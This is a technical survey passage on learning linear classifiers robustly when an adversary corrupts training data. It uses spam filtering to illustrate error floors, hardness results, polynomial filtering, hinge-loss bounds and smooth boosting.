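A simpler hypothesis would draw one linear classifier at random for each message and use its answer. Blanc proves that for some classes, such mixtures cannot reach the optimal error. The counterexample is a class in which each classifier labels exactly one of several points +1, and the same idea works for linear classifiers on a triangle.

Suppose 1,000 training examples contain 700 at the centre of a triangle, all labelled +1, and 100 at each corner, all labelled −1. The examples at one corner are all fake, and honest examples never fall there. The true classifier is a straight line with that corner and the centre on its +1 side and the other two corners on its −1 side. A learner cannot tell from the sample which corner is fake.

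No line can put the centre on one side and all three corners on the other, so every linear classifier disagrees with the sample on at least one of these four locations. Misclassifying a single corner gives the lowest error on the sample. A mixture of linear classifiers can spread this error evenly over the three corners, but two of them are genuine, and each of those makes up 100/900, or 11.1%, of the clean data. The mixture's error is therefore at least 2/3 × 11.1% = 7.4% for some choice of the fake corner, well above the optimal 5.6%.

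A majority vote of three lines, each misclassifying a different corner, labels the centre +1 and all the corners −1. It makes no mistakes on clean data in any of the three cases. This combined rule isn't a linear classifier, so a system that requires a single weight vector cannot use it.

### Coin flips against the stronger adversaries

Under nasty noise, the same learner has an error of at most 3η/2, plus sampling error. It is expected to make at most ηm/2 mistakes on the honest examples that survive, and in the worst case it is wrong on all ηm examples the adversary replaced. At η = 0.1, these rates add up to 5% + 10% = 15%.

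Blanc also proves that no learner can do better without knowing the distribution of clean points. The adversary contradicts the labels of some points and deletes others. For example, suppose 1,000 honest emails contain 100 copies each of templates A and B and one copy each of 800 other templates, with enough features for linear classifiers to label the templates in any combination. The adversary turns 99 copies of A into mislabelled copies of B and gives the last copy of A the wrong label. Template B now has almost equal numbers of both labels, so the learner can only guess, which adds 5% to its expected error. Template A now appears only once, so the learner can't distinguish it from the 800 rare templates. Trusting the labels on rare templates is the right policy overall, but it makes the learner wrong on A, which is 10% of real mail.

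A learner that knew how common each template was would notice that A had nearly vanished. It could then flip a coin on A as well as B, which would give a total error of 10%. Blanc shows more generally that the optimal error under nasty noise is η when the learner knows the distribution of clean points. For each candidate classifier, the learner estimates how many examples the adversary must have changed if that candidate were true. The estimate counts both the labels the candidate gets wrong and the kinds of mail that are more common in the sample than they should be. The learner then chooses a hypothesis whose disagreement with each candidate is no larger than that candidate's estimate.

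The learner needs only a trustworthy *unlabelled* sample, not a formula for the distribution. The sample's size must be on the order of V/ε⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors. A mail provider may well have such a sample, since its stored mail can be intact even when the reports about it are corrupted. But nobody has found a way to run this learner with a modest number of ERM steps, and Blanc lists that as an open problem.

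When the adversary can change only labels, the optimal error is also η, and ERM steps are enough to reach it. The learner needs a hypothesis whose disagreement with each classifier c is at most the fraction of labels that c gets wrong. The true classifier gets at most a fraction η wrong, so the hypothesis's disagreement with it is at most η. Blanc notes that this condition is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a requirement from research on algorithmic fairness that a predictor's errors not correlate with any function in a given set, such as membership in a protected group. The majority votes use on the order of 1/ε² classifiers instead of seven, and the sample size grows like V/ε⁴.

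No single learner is optimal for both malicious noise and label noise. Suppose a sample of 1,000 contains 150 copies of an invoice, 100 labelled spam and 50 labelled ordinary. If an adversary inserted the 50 copies labelled ordinary, the noise rate is 5% and the invoice is spam, so the learner must answer "spam" at least 3/4 of the time to reach the optimal error. If the adversary instead flipped the labels on the other 100, the noise rate is 10% and the invoice is ordinary mail, so the learner can answer "spam" at most 2/3 of the time. No learner can meet both conditions, so the user has to choose a noise model before training.

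### Fixed answers without a heavy point

Many systems can't give random answers, for example because users complain when the same message gets two different verdicts. Blanc shows that these systems can keep most of the gain from randomness as long as no single message has a high probability. The system flips a coin once for each possible message and reuses the result. In practice, it can compute the flip from the message with a suitable hash function, so identical messages always get the same answer.

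With millions of different messages, the lucky and unlucky flips nearly cancel out. If no point has probability above p, the remaining imbalance adds an error of order √(p ln(1/δ)). For p = one in a million and δ = 0.001, that is about 0.3 percentage points, up to a constant factor. But if one invoice template makes up 11% of mail, the outcome depends on a single flip, and the deterministic floor applies again. A provider might then do better to inspect the invoice, since a single template with hundreds of contradictory reports is easy to find.

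### The floors at a noise rate of 10%

These are the lowest errors a learner can guarantee on the worst clean data, given unlimited examples and computing time:

| Adversary | Fixed answers | Coin flips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | 0 | 0 |
| Malicious noise | η/(1 − η) = 11.1% | ½·η/(1 − η) = 5.6% |
| Nasty noise, distribution unknown | 2η = 20% | 3η/2 = 15% |
| Nasty noise, distribution known | 2η = 20% | η = 10% |
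| Adversarial label noise | 2η = 20% | η = 10% |

Knowing the distribution doesn't lower the minimum error any learner can guarantee under malicious noise, because worlds A and B have the same clean distribution and differ only in the label of u.

Solving the formulas for η gives the largest noise rate compatible with a target error. For a target error of 5% under malicious noise, the limit is 4.8% with fixed answers and 9.1% with coin flips. Under nasty noise with an unknown distribution, the limits are 2.5% and 3.3%, respectively.

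### When the floor does not apply

The two-world argument requires two classifiers that both fit everything the learner may assume but disagree on a region of a particular probability, which is η/(1 − η) for malicious noise. Honest examples outnumber fake ones in a larger region, while the adversary can still confuse the learner in a smaller one, but wrong answers there add less to the error.

A margin alone does not rule out such pairs. The messages u and v lie 0.71 from the boundaries of both classifiers, a very large margin by the usual standards, yet the lowest error any learner can reach is still η/(1 − η).

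Knowing that the data have a smooth, round distribution helps a little. For a Gaussian, two boundaries through the centre at an angle of 20° disagree on 20/180, or 11.1%, of the points. At η = 0.1, the adversary can fill the wedges between them with mislabelled points of matching density, so the data again look the same whichever boundary is correct. Because no single point carries much weight, a boundary halfway between the two is wrong on only 5.6% of points in either case. No classifier can do better in both cases, so the error cannot go to zero while η stays fixed, even if the learner knows the Gaussian distribution exactly.

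Tight clusters can remove the error floor. Suppose clean mail consists of four groups, each with a single correct label and 25% of the mail, and each so compact that no relevant boundary passes through it. Any two classifiers that disagree then do so on at least 25% of mail. In a sample of 900 honest reports and 100 fakes, each group has about 225 honest reports. A classifier that mislabels a group therefore makes at least about 225 mistakes, while the true classifier makes at most 100, so ERM labels every group correctly. Even if a nasty adversary replaces 100 of 1,000 examples, all in one group, about 150 honest ones remain there, and ERM still makes no errors on clean mail. Theorems that combine a margin with dense clusters rely on the same effect, but use the hinge loss in place of ERM.

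## Reaching that error in feasible computing time

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) reaches the lowest error possible with fixed answers, but only if the learner can find the classifier that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. With two features, a straight line can label 1,000 points in about a million different ways, and a computer can try them all. With 100 features there are about 10¹⁴⁰ ways. Linear programming avoids this search on clean data, but on corrupted data the learner would also have to work out which examples to ignore.

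### Why ERM is hard

Approximate answers are no easier to find. Guruswami and Raghavendra, and independently Feldman and colleagues, proved in 2006 that even when some linear classifier agrees with 99% of a data set, finding one that agrees with 51% is NP-hard. The same is true for 99.9% and 50.1%. An efficient method for either task would make every problem in NP efficiently solvable, which few computer scientists think possible. The theorem uses the noise model of agnostic learning, in which any disagreement with the given labels counts as a mistake.

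Tiegel (2022), in *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems*, notes that results of this type cover only learners whose output must have a set form, here a linear classifier. They might not apply to a learner that returns a polynomial or a majority vote. Daniely (2016) largely ruled out such alternatives, again for agnostic learning, using points whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. If certain random logical formulas are as hard to analyse as most experts believe, no efficient learner can find a rule of any form that is noticeably better than a coin flip, even when some linear classifier is almost always right.

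As Servedio explains, hardness results that apply to learners with any form of output need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, usually that random instances of some problem are hard. Tiegel reached Daniely's conclusion from a worst-case assumption that cryptographers already rely on. It states that no efficient algorithm can roughly estimate the length of the shortest nonzero vector in every lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). In Tiegel's theorem, the best linear classifier's error can be as low as exp(−(log d)^(1−c)), for a constant c between 0 and 1. This goes to zero as d grows, but more slowly than any fixed power of 1/d.

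### What this means for inserted points

These theorems are about labels that don't fit, but they also apply to malicious noise. Suppose the best linear classifier w* is wrong on 1% of a data set. Let clean examples be random draws from the 99% that w* gets right, and let the adversary, at a noise rate of 1%, submit random draws from the rest. The learner's sample then has the same distribution as one drawn from the original data set. A classifier with 40% error on the clean part would agree with at least 0.99 × 0.60, or about 59%, of the labels in the whole data set. Finding a linear classifier that does this is NP-hard in general, and under the assumptions of Daniely and Tiegel, no efficient learner can do it with any other kind of rule either. The same holds for the stronger nasty noise.

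Kearns and Li used this translation in both directions. They turn an efficient algorithm that finds a classifier with at most r times the fewest possible disagreements into a learner that tolerates malicious noise at rate ε/(8r). Conversely, they turn an efficient learner that tolerates a rate of ε/r, and outputs a classifier from the class it is learning, into an algorithm that comes within a factor of 2r of the fewest disagreements. For linear classifiers, the 2006 results rule out efficient approximation within any constant factor. Therefore, no efficient learner that outputs a linear classifier can tolerate a noise rate that is a fixed fraction of ε on arbitrary data.

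The translation requires freedom to choose the clean distribution. If an adversary flips labels on Gaussian data, the examples that w* still classifies correctly are generally no longer Gaussian. A hardness result for flipped labels on Gaussian data therefore does not directly apply to points inserted into Gaussian data.

Tiegel's hard data set also has a very unusual shape. It starts as thin parallel layers with alternating labels, stacked along a secret direction. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the stack from a Gaussian cloud with random labels without being given the direction. A polynomial that changes sign between the layers classifies nearly all the points correctly. Tiegel then gives each point a new feature for every product of its coordinates up to some degree, which turns the polynomial into a linear classifier. Real mail is unlikely to have this shape, so assumptions about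 the clean data could make the problem easier.

### What is efficient on arbitrary data

With no assumptions, efficient learners can still tolerate very low noise rates. Kearns and Li show how to convert any learner for clean data into one that tolerates such noise. Suppose the original learner needs s examples to reach an error of ε/8 with probability 1/2. They run it on many separate batches of s examples, in the hope that at least one batch contains no corruption.

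A batch is free of corruption with probability (1 − η)^s. At η = 1/s this is about 37%, so a few dozen batches will almost certainly produce a good classifier. At η = (ln s)/s the probability drops to about 1/s. The proof uses the more cautious 1/s² and runs 2s² ln(3/δ) batches, which is still polynomial in s.

The learner can't tell which batches were clean, so it tests all the classifiers on further examples from the same corrupted source and keeps the one with the fewest disagreements. This works as long as η is at most ε/8. A classifier with a clean error of ε/8 then disagrees with at most about ε/4 of the test examples, whatever the adversary does, while one with a clean error above ε disagrees with at least about 7ε/8.

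For linear classifiers, s grows roughly like d/ε. The method therefore tolerates a noise rate of order ε/d with a few dozen batches, and of order (ε/d)·ln(d/ε) with the full number of batches used in the proof. With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, s is about 8,000 if constants are ignored. The lower rate is then 0.0125%, or one corrupted example per batch on average, and about 40 batches are enough for δ = 0.001. The higher rate is 0.11%, but it requires about a billion batches in the proof. A learner with unlimited computing time could tolerate almost 9.1% at the same target error.

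Tiegel notes that efficient agnostic learning is also possible when the best classifier's error is at most of order (log d)/d. A gap remains between that level and the level where Tiegel's hardness theorem begins to apply.

### Filtering the data and fitting a polynomial

A learner that knows the distribution of clean points can handle much higher noise rates. Suppose it has a trustworthy sample of unlabelled clean points, called the reference sample, and the clean distribution is hypercontractive, which limits how far a polynomial's values can spread. Specifically, there must be a constant A such that, for any polynomial p of degree ℓ and any t ≥ 2, the average of |p(x)|^t is at most (At)^(ℓt) times the t-th power of the average of |p(x)|. All log-concave distributions, including Gaussians, satisfy this.

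Polynomial regression, which Kalai and colleagues introduced for agnostic learning, replaces the search for a linear classifier with an easier problem. It finds the polynomial p of degree ℓ that minimises the average of |y − p(x)|, then labels each point by whether p(x) exceeds a threshold. With a threshold drawn at random between −1 and 1, the chance of a mistake on an example is at most |y − p(x)|/2, and the best threshold does at least as well on the whole sample as a random one does on average. If some polynomial p* stays close to the true labels, a flipped label adds about 2 to its absolute error, equivalent to one mistake. The method therefore makes few mistakes beyond the flipped labels.

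Because a single inserted point far from the origin can ruin this fit, researchers widely believed that polynomial approximation helped only against label noise. In 2025 Klivans and colleagues showed that it also works against nasty noise if the learner first filters the data:

1. Collect all polynomials of degree up to 2ℓ that are close to zero on average over the reference sample and whose squares have a bounded average. Discard any training point at which one of them is extremely large.
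2. Find the polynomial in this collection with the largest total over the remaining training points. If the total is small enough, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a cutoff that the polynomial's absolute value exceeds at least twice as often in the training data as in the reference sample. Delete the training points beyond the cutoff and go back to step 2.

Such a cutoff always exists. If, for every cutoff, points beyond it were less than twice as common in the training data as in the reference sample, the polynomial's average on the training data would be at most about twice its small average on the reference sample, and the procedure would already have stopped. Step 3 deletes at least twice as many points as clean data would have beyond the cutoff, so at least half of the deleted points are fake. Each round deletes at least one point, and convex optimisation finds the polynomial efficiently.

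On clean data, p* is close to 1 or −1, so (p*)² − 1 is close to zero on average. The filter checks this polynomial along with the others, which is why it needs degree 2ℓ. The fakes that survive therefore cannot add much more to the absolute error of p* than the same number of flipped labels would.

Suppose a nasty adversary replaces 100 of 1,000 examples. If the filter removes 60 of the fakes, it also removes at most about 60 honest examples. Polynomial regression then makes at most about 40 mistakes on the remaining honest examples, one for each remaining fake. In the worst case, the classifier is also wrong on the 60 honest examples that the filter deleted and the 100 that the adversary deleted. The total is 200, an error of 20%, however many fakes the filter removes. Adding the approximation and sampling errors gives 2η + ε, the lowest error possible with fixed answers.

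The learner outputs a polynomial threshold function, so the NP-hardness results for learners that must output a linear classifier don't apply to it. The hardness results of Daniely and Tiegel don't apply either, because of its assumption about the data. Its weak point is the running time, which on Gaussian data is about d raised to a power of order 1/ε⁸.

### When most of the data is fake

Under heavy contamination, where the whole sample can be up to Q times as large as its clean part, deleting one honest example for every fake could remove all the honest data. Klivans and colleagues therefore make the filter more selective by replacing the factor of 2 in step 3 with 2Q/ε. With Q = 10 and ε = 0.1, the factor is 200. A sample with 1,000 honest examples can contain up to 9,000 fakes, and even if the filter deletes nearly everything it can, it removes only about 50 honest examples in this step.

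The fakes that survive the filter may still outnumber the honest examples, so the polynomial must be close to the classifier f on the fakes too. The proof uses two polynomials with p_down(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ p_up(x) at every point. Their gap, p_up − p_down, is itself a polynomial and has a small average on clean data, so the filter keeps its total over the surviving points small. Since f lies between the two polynomials, p_down is then close to f on the surviving fakes, wherever the adversary put them. Polynomial regression on the filtered data therefore gives an error of at most Q times the lowest fraction of mistakes on the full data set, plus ε.

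Some classes, such as monotone functions, have good polynomial approximations but no good sandwiching polynomials. In a monotone function, switching a feature on can change the answer only from −1 to +1. Suppose all honest examples have the same label, and the adversary adds equally many random points with the opposite label. In high dimensions, one random point rarely has every feature of another, so some monotone function fits all the data and the learner cannot tell which examples are honest. Klivans and colleagues use this example to prove that learning monotone functions under heavy contamination takes exponentially many examples, even at Q = 2.

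For a single linear classifier on Gaussian data, the heavy-contamination method runs in time d raised to a power of order Q²/ε⁴. It also covers malicious noise, with Q = 1/(1 − η). The true classifier is wrong on at most a fraction η of the full data set, so the error is at most η/(1 − η) + ε, which is the best possible with fixed answers. If spammers can add reports but not delete any, this method has a lower error bound and a smaller exponent than the method for nasty noise.

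### From 2η to η

Blanc's randomised learner for a known distribution halves the error under nasty noise by estimating how much corruption each candidate classifier would imply. However, Blanc left open how to run it with a reasonable number of ERM steps. Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues solved this problem in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (September 2026) using online optimisation, a method for making a series of choices when the payoff of each is known only afterwards.

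In each round, the learner has a weighted mixture of linear classifiers and classifies each message by their weighted majority vote. To estimate the corruption for a candidate classifier c, it takes the messages on which c agrees with the vote and flags each with probability t/(1 + t), where t is the majority's lead over the minority as a share of the votes. The estimate is the share of training examples that are flagged or that c gets wrong, minus the share of reference messages that are flagged.

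If c is the true classifier and nobody has tampered with the data, c makes no errors and the two shares of flagged messages nearly cancel. Each example the adversary changes raises the estimate by at most one example's share of the sample, so the estimate for the true classifier is at most η plus sampling error.

The learner wants a small *excess* for every c, meaning the vote's disagreement with c on the reference sample minus the estimated corruption for c. Suppose 60% of the mixture classifies a message as spam, so the vote is "spam". A classifier drawn from the mixture disagrees with the vote 40% of the time. When it agrees, the learner flags the message with probability 0.2/1.2 = 1/6, which adds 60% × 1/6 = 10%. A copy in the reference sample therefore contributes 40% + 10% = 50% to the excess. A training copy subtracts 50% if it is labelled spam and 60% if it is labelled ordinary mail.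 For any split of the votes, reference messages contribute exactly 50% and training examples subtract at least 50%, so the excess averaged over the mixture is never positive.

The true classifier could still have a large excess despite this average, because it may have little weight in the mixture. After each round, the learner therefore looks for a classifier with a high total excess so far and moves some weight towards it. Finding such a classifier is an ERM problem with weighted examples. A standard theorem on online optimisation guarantees that, over enough rounds, no fixed classifier has an average excess much above the average for the mixtures the learner used. That average is at most about zero. The guarantee covers the true classifier even though the learner never identifies it, so the average error of the votes over the rounds is at most η + ε. For each new message, the final hypothesis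 picks one of the rounds at random and answers with that round's vote.

The number of ERM calls grows like 1/ε⁴. With the constants in the proof it is (300/ε)⁴, or about 80 trillion at ε = 0.1. The learner may be able to stop much earlier, because the error bound holds once the largest average excess so far is small enough, and one extra ERM call finds that excess.

Each of these calls is NP-hard in the worst case, so Klivans and colleagues also give a version without ERM. It replaces the mixture with a single polynomial of degree ℓ and the vote with the polynomial's sign. The excess is then a linear function of the coefficients plus a constant, so the learner can take a small step in the direction that raises it and scale the coefficients back if they grow too large. Before each step, the learner filters the training data again, because fake points could otherwise distort the estimate of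 corruption. The filter reweights the points in each round according to the current polynomial. Repeated filtering is safe because, apart from a small initial loss, it never removes more honest examples than fake ones in total. Klivans and colleagues had the idea of reweighting the filter, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the proof.

This was the first learner to reach error η + ε for linear classifiers on Gaussian data in polynomial time for any fixed ε.

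### What it costs

For a single linear classifier on Gaussian data, the running time is about d^(1/ε²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent. The degree of the polynomial is also about 1/ε². With d = 100 this gives:

| Excess error ε | Degree | Steps | Coefficients in the polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 11 | 10²² | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 0.2 | 25 | 10⁵⁰ | 10²⁶ |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10²⁰⁰ | 9 × 10⁵⁸ |

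At ε = 0.1, no computer could store the polynomial, even at degree 100. The theorem's proof requires an approximation error of ε/512, which raises the degree to hundreds of millions.

Results for adversarial label noise suggest that the exponent may be hard to improve. Tiegel shows that if the lattice problems are hard, getting within ε of the best classifier's error on Gaussian data takes time d to a power of nearly 1/ε². Huang and Juba (2026), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals*, prove a related limit that holds even if the boundary passes through the origin. They assume that Learning With Errors, the problem of telling slightly inaccurate linear equations from random ones, takes nearly exponential time. Under that assumption, for any c > 0, no polynomial-time learner can guarantee an error within 1/(log d)^(1/2+c) of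 the best classifier's.

These bounds don't rule out a much faster learner that reaches an error of η + ε on clean data at a noise rate of 10%. The hardness results concern learners that come within ε of the best possible disagreement with the corrupted labels, while a classifier with a clean error of η + ε can disagree with up to 2η + ε of them. In Huang and Juba's hard data sets, even the best linear classifier is only slightly better than a coin flip. Treating its mistakes as corruption makes η nearly 50%, so the bound of 2η + ε is close to 100%, and almost any classifier satisfies it.

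With two or three features, the ERM-based methods are worth running. A plane can label 1,000 points in about 330 million ways, few enough for a computer to check. Plain ERM then gives an error of about 2η under nasty noise. The online method can bring this close to η, but it needs many more ERM calls, a clean reference sample and randomised answers. At η = 0.1 the error falls from 20% to little more than 10%, which may justify the effort, but at η = 0.001 it falls by only 0.1 percentage points.

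With 100 features, none of the polynomial methods is practical at a useful accuracy. A filter of degree 2 has only 5,151 coefficients and can still remove crude outliers, but the theorems give no useful error bound at that degree. Much faster algorithms exist for data of known shape if the user accepts an error of a constant times η. A constant of 10 gives an error of only 1% when η = 0.001, but a constant of 5 gives 50%, no better than a coin flip, when η = 0.1. A user with that much corruption needs a method with a smaller constant or clean data with more structure, such as a margin.

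## Minimising the hinge loss when only a margin is known

A user who knows nothing about the clean data except its margin γ can minimise the hinge loss in polynomial time. The resulting classifier is wrong on at most about a fraction η/γ of the clean training data, where η is the noise rate. With a margin of 0.1, that is roughly ten times the noise rate. Other convex losses can improve on this by at most a factor of about two, and most are much worse.

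### The basic guarantee

The training set contains n clean examples and k inserted ones. Every point has length at most 1, and the learner minimises the total hinge loss over all weight vectors of length at most 1/γ. The proof compares the minimiser with the true classifier, scaled up to length 1/γ:

1. Every clean point is at least γ from the true boundary. Its score under the scaled classifier is therefore at least γ × 1/γ = 1, and its hinge loss is zero.
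2. An inserted point has length at most 1, so its score is at least −1/γ and its loss at most 1 + 1/γ.
3. The true classifier's total loss is therefore at most k(1 + 1/γ), and the minimiser's total cannot be higher.
4. Each clean example that the minimiser gets wrong adds at least 1 to its total, so it gets at most k(1 + 1/γ) of them wrong.

Dividing by n, with k/n = η/(1 − η), gives

error on the clean training points ≤ η(1 + 1/γ)/(1 − η).

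At η = 0.01, the bound for a margin of 0.1 is 0.01 × 11/0.99, or about 11%. For a margin of 0.01 it is 102%, which guarantees nothing. Ben-David, Loker and colleagues use the same argument in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (2012) to bound the error on the whole corrupted data set by η(1 + 1/γ).

Getting the error down to ε requires a noise rate of at most about εγ. When ε and γ are both 0.1, the limit is 0.9%, compared with 9.1% for ERM.

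Nasty noise raises the bound only slightly. In the worst case the classifier also misclassifies the honest examples that the adversary deleted, so the bound becomes η(2 + 1/γ), or 12% instead of 11% in the first example.

### The sampling term

The error on fresh mail can be higher than on the clean training points, because the learner fitted its weights to those points. Larsen and Schalburg (2025), in *Tight Generalization Bounds for Large-Margin Halfspaces*, review the known bounds on this gap, which depend on the margin and not on the number of features. One of them, due to Bartlett and Mendelson, has order 1/(γ√n). With explicit constants, it adds

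2/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

to the guarantee, with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound covers all the allowed weight vectors at once, so it still holds although the fakes influenced which one the learner chose. With γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, it adds 2.2 percentage points for a million clean examples but 22 for ten thousand.

Without corruption, far fewer examples are enough, of order 1/(γ²ε) according to *A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025). Larsen and Schalburg's bound, which they prove is tight up to a constant factor, comes close to this when few training points lie near the boundary. Here, each clean point with a score below 1/2 has a loss above 1/2, so the share of such points is at most twice the basic guarantee. All other clean points are at least γ/2 from the learned boundary. Applying the bound therefore doubles the first term of the guarantee,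 but the sampling term can shrink almost as fast as 1/(γ²n). This is worthwhile when corruption is so rare that sampling error dominates.

### Why one fake can outweigh many honest points

The factor 1/γ reflects how much harder a fake can pull on the weights than an honest point. An honest point at the edge of the margin pulls in the direction of the true classifier with a strength of only γ. A fake of length 1 can lie along that direction with the wrong label. It then pulls the other way with a strength of 1, however wrong the classifier is, and can cancel 1/γ such honest points.

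Fake points also exert a stronger combined pull when they are aligned. A hundred copies of one unit vector pull with a combined strength of 100, whereas a hundred unit vectors in random directions typically pull with a combined strength of about 10. Talwar notes that for arbitrary inserted points, the only general bound on the total pull is the number of points.

Ben-David and colleagues give an example with a single feature. Suppose 990 honest points are split equally between 0.01, with label +1, and −0.01, with label −1. The adversary adds five points at 1 with label −1 and five at −1 with label +1. For weights w between −1 and 100, raising w by 1 reduces the total hinge loss on the honest points by 990 × 0.01 = 9.9 but increases the loss on the ten fakes by 10. The hinge loss is therefore smallest at w = −1, which misclassifies every honest point. The total loss there is 999.9, compared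 with 1,010 for the true classifier at w = 100. The margin is 0.01 and the noise rate is 1%, so the basic guarantee was vacuous in this case.

If the honest points move closer to zero, even fewer fake points are enough. Ben-David and colleagues prove that without a margin, every convex loss can fail this way at any noise rate above zero, with error arbitrarily close to 100%.

### Other convex losses

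A convex loss never gets flatter as the score falls, so a point with a score of −20 contributes at least as large a gradient as a point of the same length with a score of 0. The hinge loss is the mildest case because its slope is the same at both scores. The table compares four losses for a point of length 1, and its last column follows the analysis by Ben-David and colleagues.

| Loss at score z | Pull at z = −20 | Growth of the worst-case error with 1/γ |
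|---|---|---|
| Hinge: max(0, 1 − z) | 1 | Linear |
| Logistic: ln(1 + e^(−z)) | Just under 1 | Linear |
| Squared hinge: max(0, 1 − z)² | 42 | Quadratic |
| Exponential: e^(−z) | 485 million | Exponential |

They also prove that for every convex loss, there is data with margin γ on which the error on the whole corrupted data set is at least η(1 + 1/γ)/2, or 50% if that is smaller. This lower bound is half the upper bound for the hinge loss.

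Long and Servedio (2011), in *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, prove a similar limit for clean error. They show that no method that minimises a convex loss can guarantee an error of ε when the malicious noise rate is 16εγ. Their construction needs only two features. The true classifier has weights (√(1 − γ²), γ), and all the honest points are exactly γ from its boundary. The last column gives the expected numbers in a sample of 10,000 with γ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, which makes η = 0.08:

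| Point | Label | Origin | Share of the sample | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (γ/√(1 − γ²), 0) | +1 | Honest | (1 − η) · 2ε | 1,840 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | Honest | (1 − η)(1 − 2ε) | 7,360 |
| (1, 0) | −1 | Adversary | η/2 | 400 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | Adversary | η/2 | 400 |

The first point is about (0.05, 0), so its 1,840 copies pull the first weight up with a strength of about 92. The 400 fakes at (1, 0) pull it down with a strength of 400. The first weight therefore ends up negative, and the classifier gets all 1,840 copies wrong, which is 20% of the honest examples and twice the target error. (The fakes at (0, 1) are there because some losses, such as the logistic loss, would otherwise keep falling as the second weight grew and never reach a minimum.)

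The minimiser of the hinge loss is (−1, 1), with a total loss of about 2,730. The true classifier, scaled to length 20, has a higher total loss of about 9,190, but it makes only 800 mistakes on the sample, compared with 2,240 for the minimiser.

The proof uses only the slope of the loss at a score of zero, so it works for any convex loss that is decreasing at zero. It also covers common penalties on the weights, such as their squared length. The factor of 16 leaves room for random variation in the sample. In the example, 93 fakes at (1, 0) would be enough to outweigh the 1,840 honest copies.

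Random label flips can also cause convex loss minimisation to fail. Long and Servedio showed this earlier for boosting methods that minimise a convex loss step by step. For any flip rate between 0 and 1/2, they construct data whose margin is small enough that such a method fails, although ERM tolerates random flips at all these rates.

### Smooth boosting

Boosting combines many weak rules, each only a little better than random guessing, into one accurate classifier. After each round, it gives more weight to the examples the rules so far get wrong. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, in effect minimises the exponential loss, so a few mislabelled examples can end up with most of the weight.

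*Smooth Boosting and Learning with Malicious Noise* (Servedio, 2003) prevents this by capping the weight of each example. Suppose 1% of m examples are corrupted, and the method for finding weak rules works as long as corrupted examples have at most 10% of the total weight. If no example has more than 10/m of the total weight, the corrupted ones cannot exceed 10%. If a booster lets weights reach 20/m, they could have 20%, and the method might fail.

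For linear classifiers, Servedio's algorithm SmoothBoost works as follows:

1. Give every example a weight of 1.
2. Take the weighted average of the vectors y x and scale it to length 1. This is the new weak rule, and its score for any point is between −1 and 1.
3. For each example, add the rule's score times the label to a running total, after subtracting a small target margin.
4. Set the example's weight to 1 if its total is negative. Otherwise, make the weight smaller the larger the total is.
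5. Stop when the average weight falls below ε/4. Until then, go back to step 2.

The final classifier uses the average of all the weak rules. Each rule is a weight vector, so the result is a single linear classifier.

An example that the rules keep misclassifying gets the maximum weight, 1, however wrong they are, much as the hinge loss limits the influence of any one example. Until the algorithm stops, the weights add up to at least εm/4, so no example has more than 4/(εm) of the total. If a fraction η′ of the sample is fake, the fake examples carry at most 4η′/ε of the total weight.

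Every honest vector y x has a component of at least γ in the direction of the true classifier, while a fake's component can be as low as −1. If the fakes have at most γ/4 of the weight, the average still has a component of at least γ/2, which is enough for a useful weak rule. This allows η′ up to εγ/16. Servedio's theorem sets the noise rate at εγ/32, to allow for samples with more fakes than expected.

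With ε and γ both 0.1, this tolerance is 0.03%, much less than the 0.9% for minimising the hinge loss, although both are of order εγ. The algorithm may also need about 130,000 rounds, but each requires little more than computing a weighted average. The Perceptron, one of the oldest algorithms for linear classifiers, has a tolerance of the same order. It corrects its weights after each mistake, and each malicious example can cause on the order of 1/γ further mistakes.

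The same cap works with other kinds of weak rule. If an efficient method finds useful weak rules under malicious noise, smooth boosting turns that method into an accurate learner that tolerates malicious noise. Blanc and colleagues extend this to nasty noise, even when the method has a guarantee only for malicious noise.

### Beyond the convex limit

Smooth boosting fails when the fake examples' share of the weight exceeds the weak rules' advantage over a coin flip. Long and Servedio therefore designed weak rules with a larger advantage. Each rule is a majority vote of k random linear classifiers, where k is about log₂(1/γ). The adversary cannot influence the vote because the classifiers are drawn without using the data.

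With probability 2^(−k), or about γ, all k random weight vectors are within 90° of the true one. Each then labels any given honest point correctly with probability at least 1/2 + γ/π. The majority vote increases this advantage over random guessing by a factor of order √k. Only roughly a γ² fraction of votes are good, so the learner draws many and keeps the one that makes the fewest mistakes on the weighted examples. A larger k would increase the advantage further, but each extra classifier halves the chance that all of them are within 90° of the true vector.

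Combined with smooth boosting, these rules tolerate malicious noise at a rate of order εγ√log(1/γ). At γ = 0.01, the square root is only about 2.6, and the constant in the proof is about 1/10,000, so the hinge loss has the better guarantee for any realistic margin. Still, the result shows that efficient algorithms can exceed the limit for convex losses. The output is a weighted vote over majority votes, not a linear classifier.

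Kernel methods, which map the points into a larger feature space and minimise a convex loss there, also output more complex rules. Birnbaum and Shwartz (2012), in *Learning Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, obtain the same √log(1/γ) improvement with a kernel method. But Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz (2012), in *The complexity of learning halfspaces using generalized linear methods*, prove that no efficient kernel method can reduce the factor 1/γ by more than a power of log(1/γ), whatever kernel and convex loss it uses.

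A learner with enough computing time can avoid the factor. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi, 2019) describes an algorithm that outputs a linear classifier with an error of at most 1.01η + ε on the corrupted data, or (1.01η + ε)/(1 − η) on the clean part. It searches for the true weights among the directions in which misclassified points vary most. The running time grows roughly like 2^(1/γ²), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is about 2,000 at γ = 0.3 but 10³⁰ at γ = 0.1. The paper also shows that learners restricted to linear classifiers cannot be much faster, assuming that 3SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time. Faster methods that avoid the limit require the clean data to have more structure, such as dense clusters or a known shape.

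### Before relying on the bound

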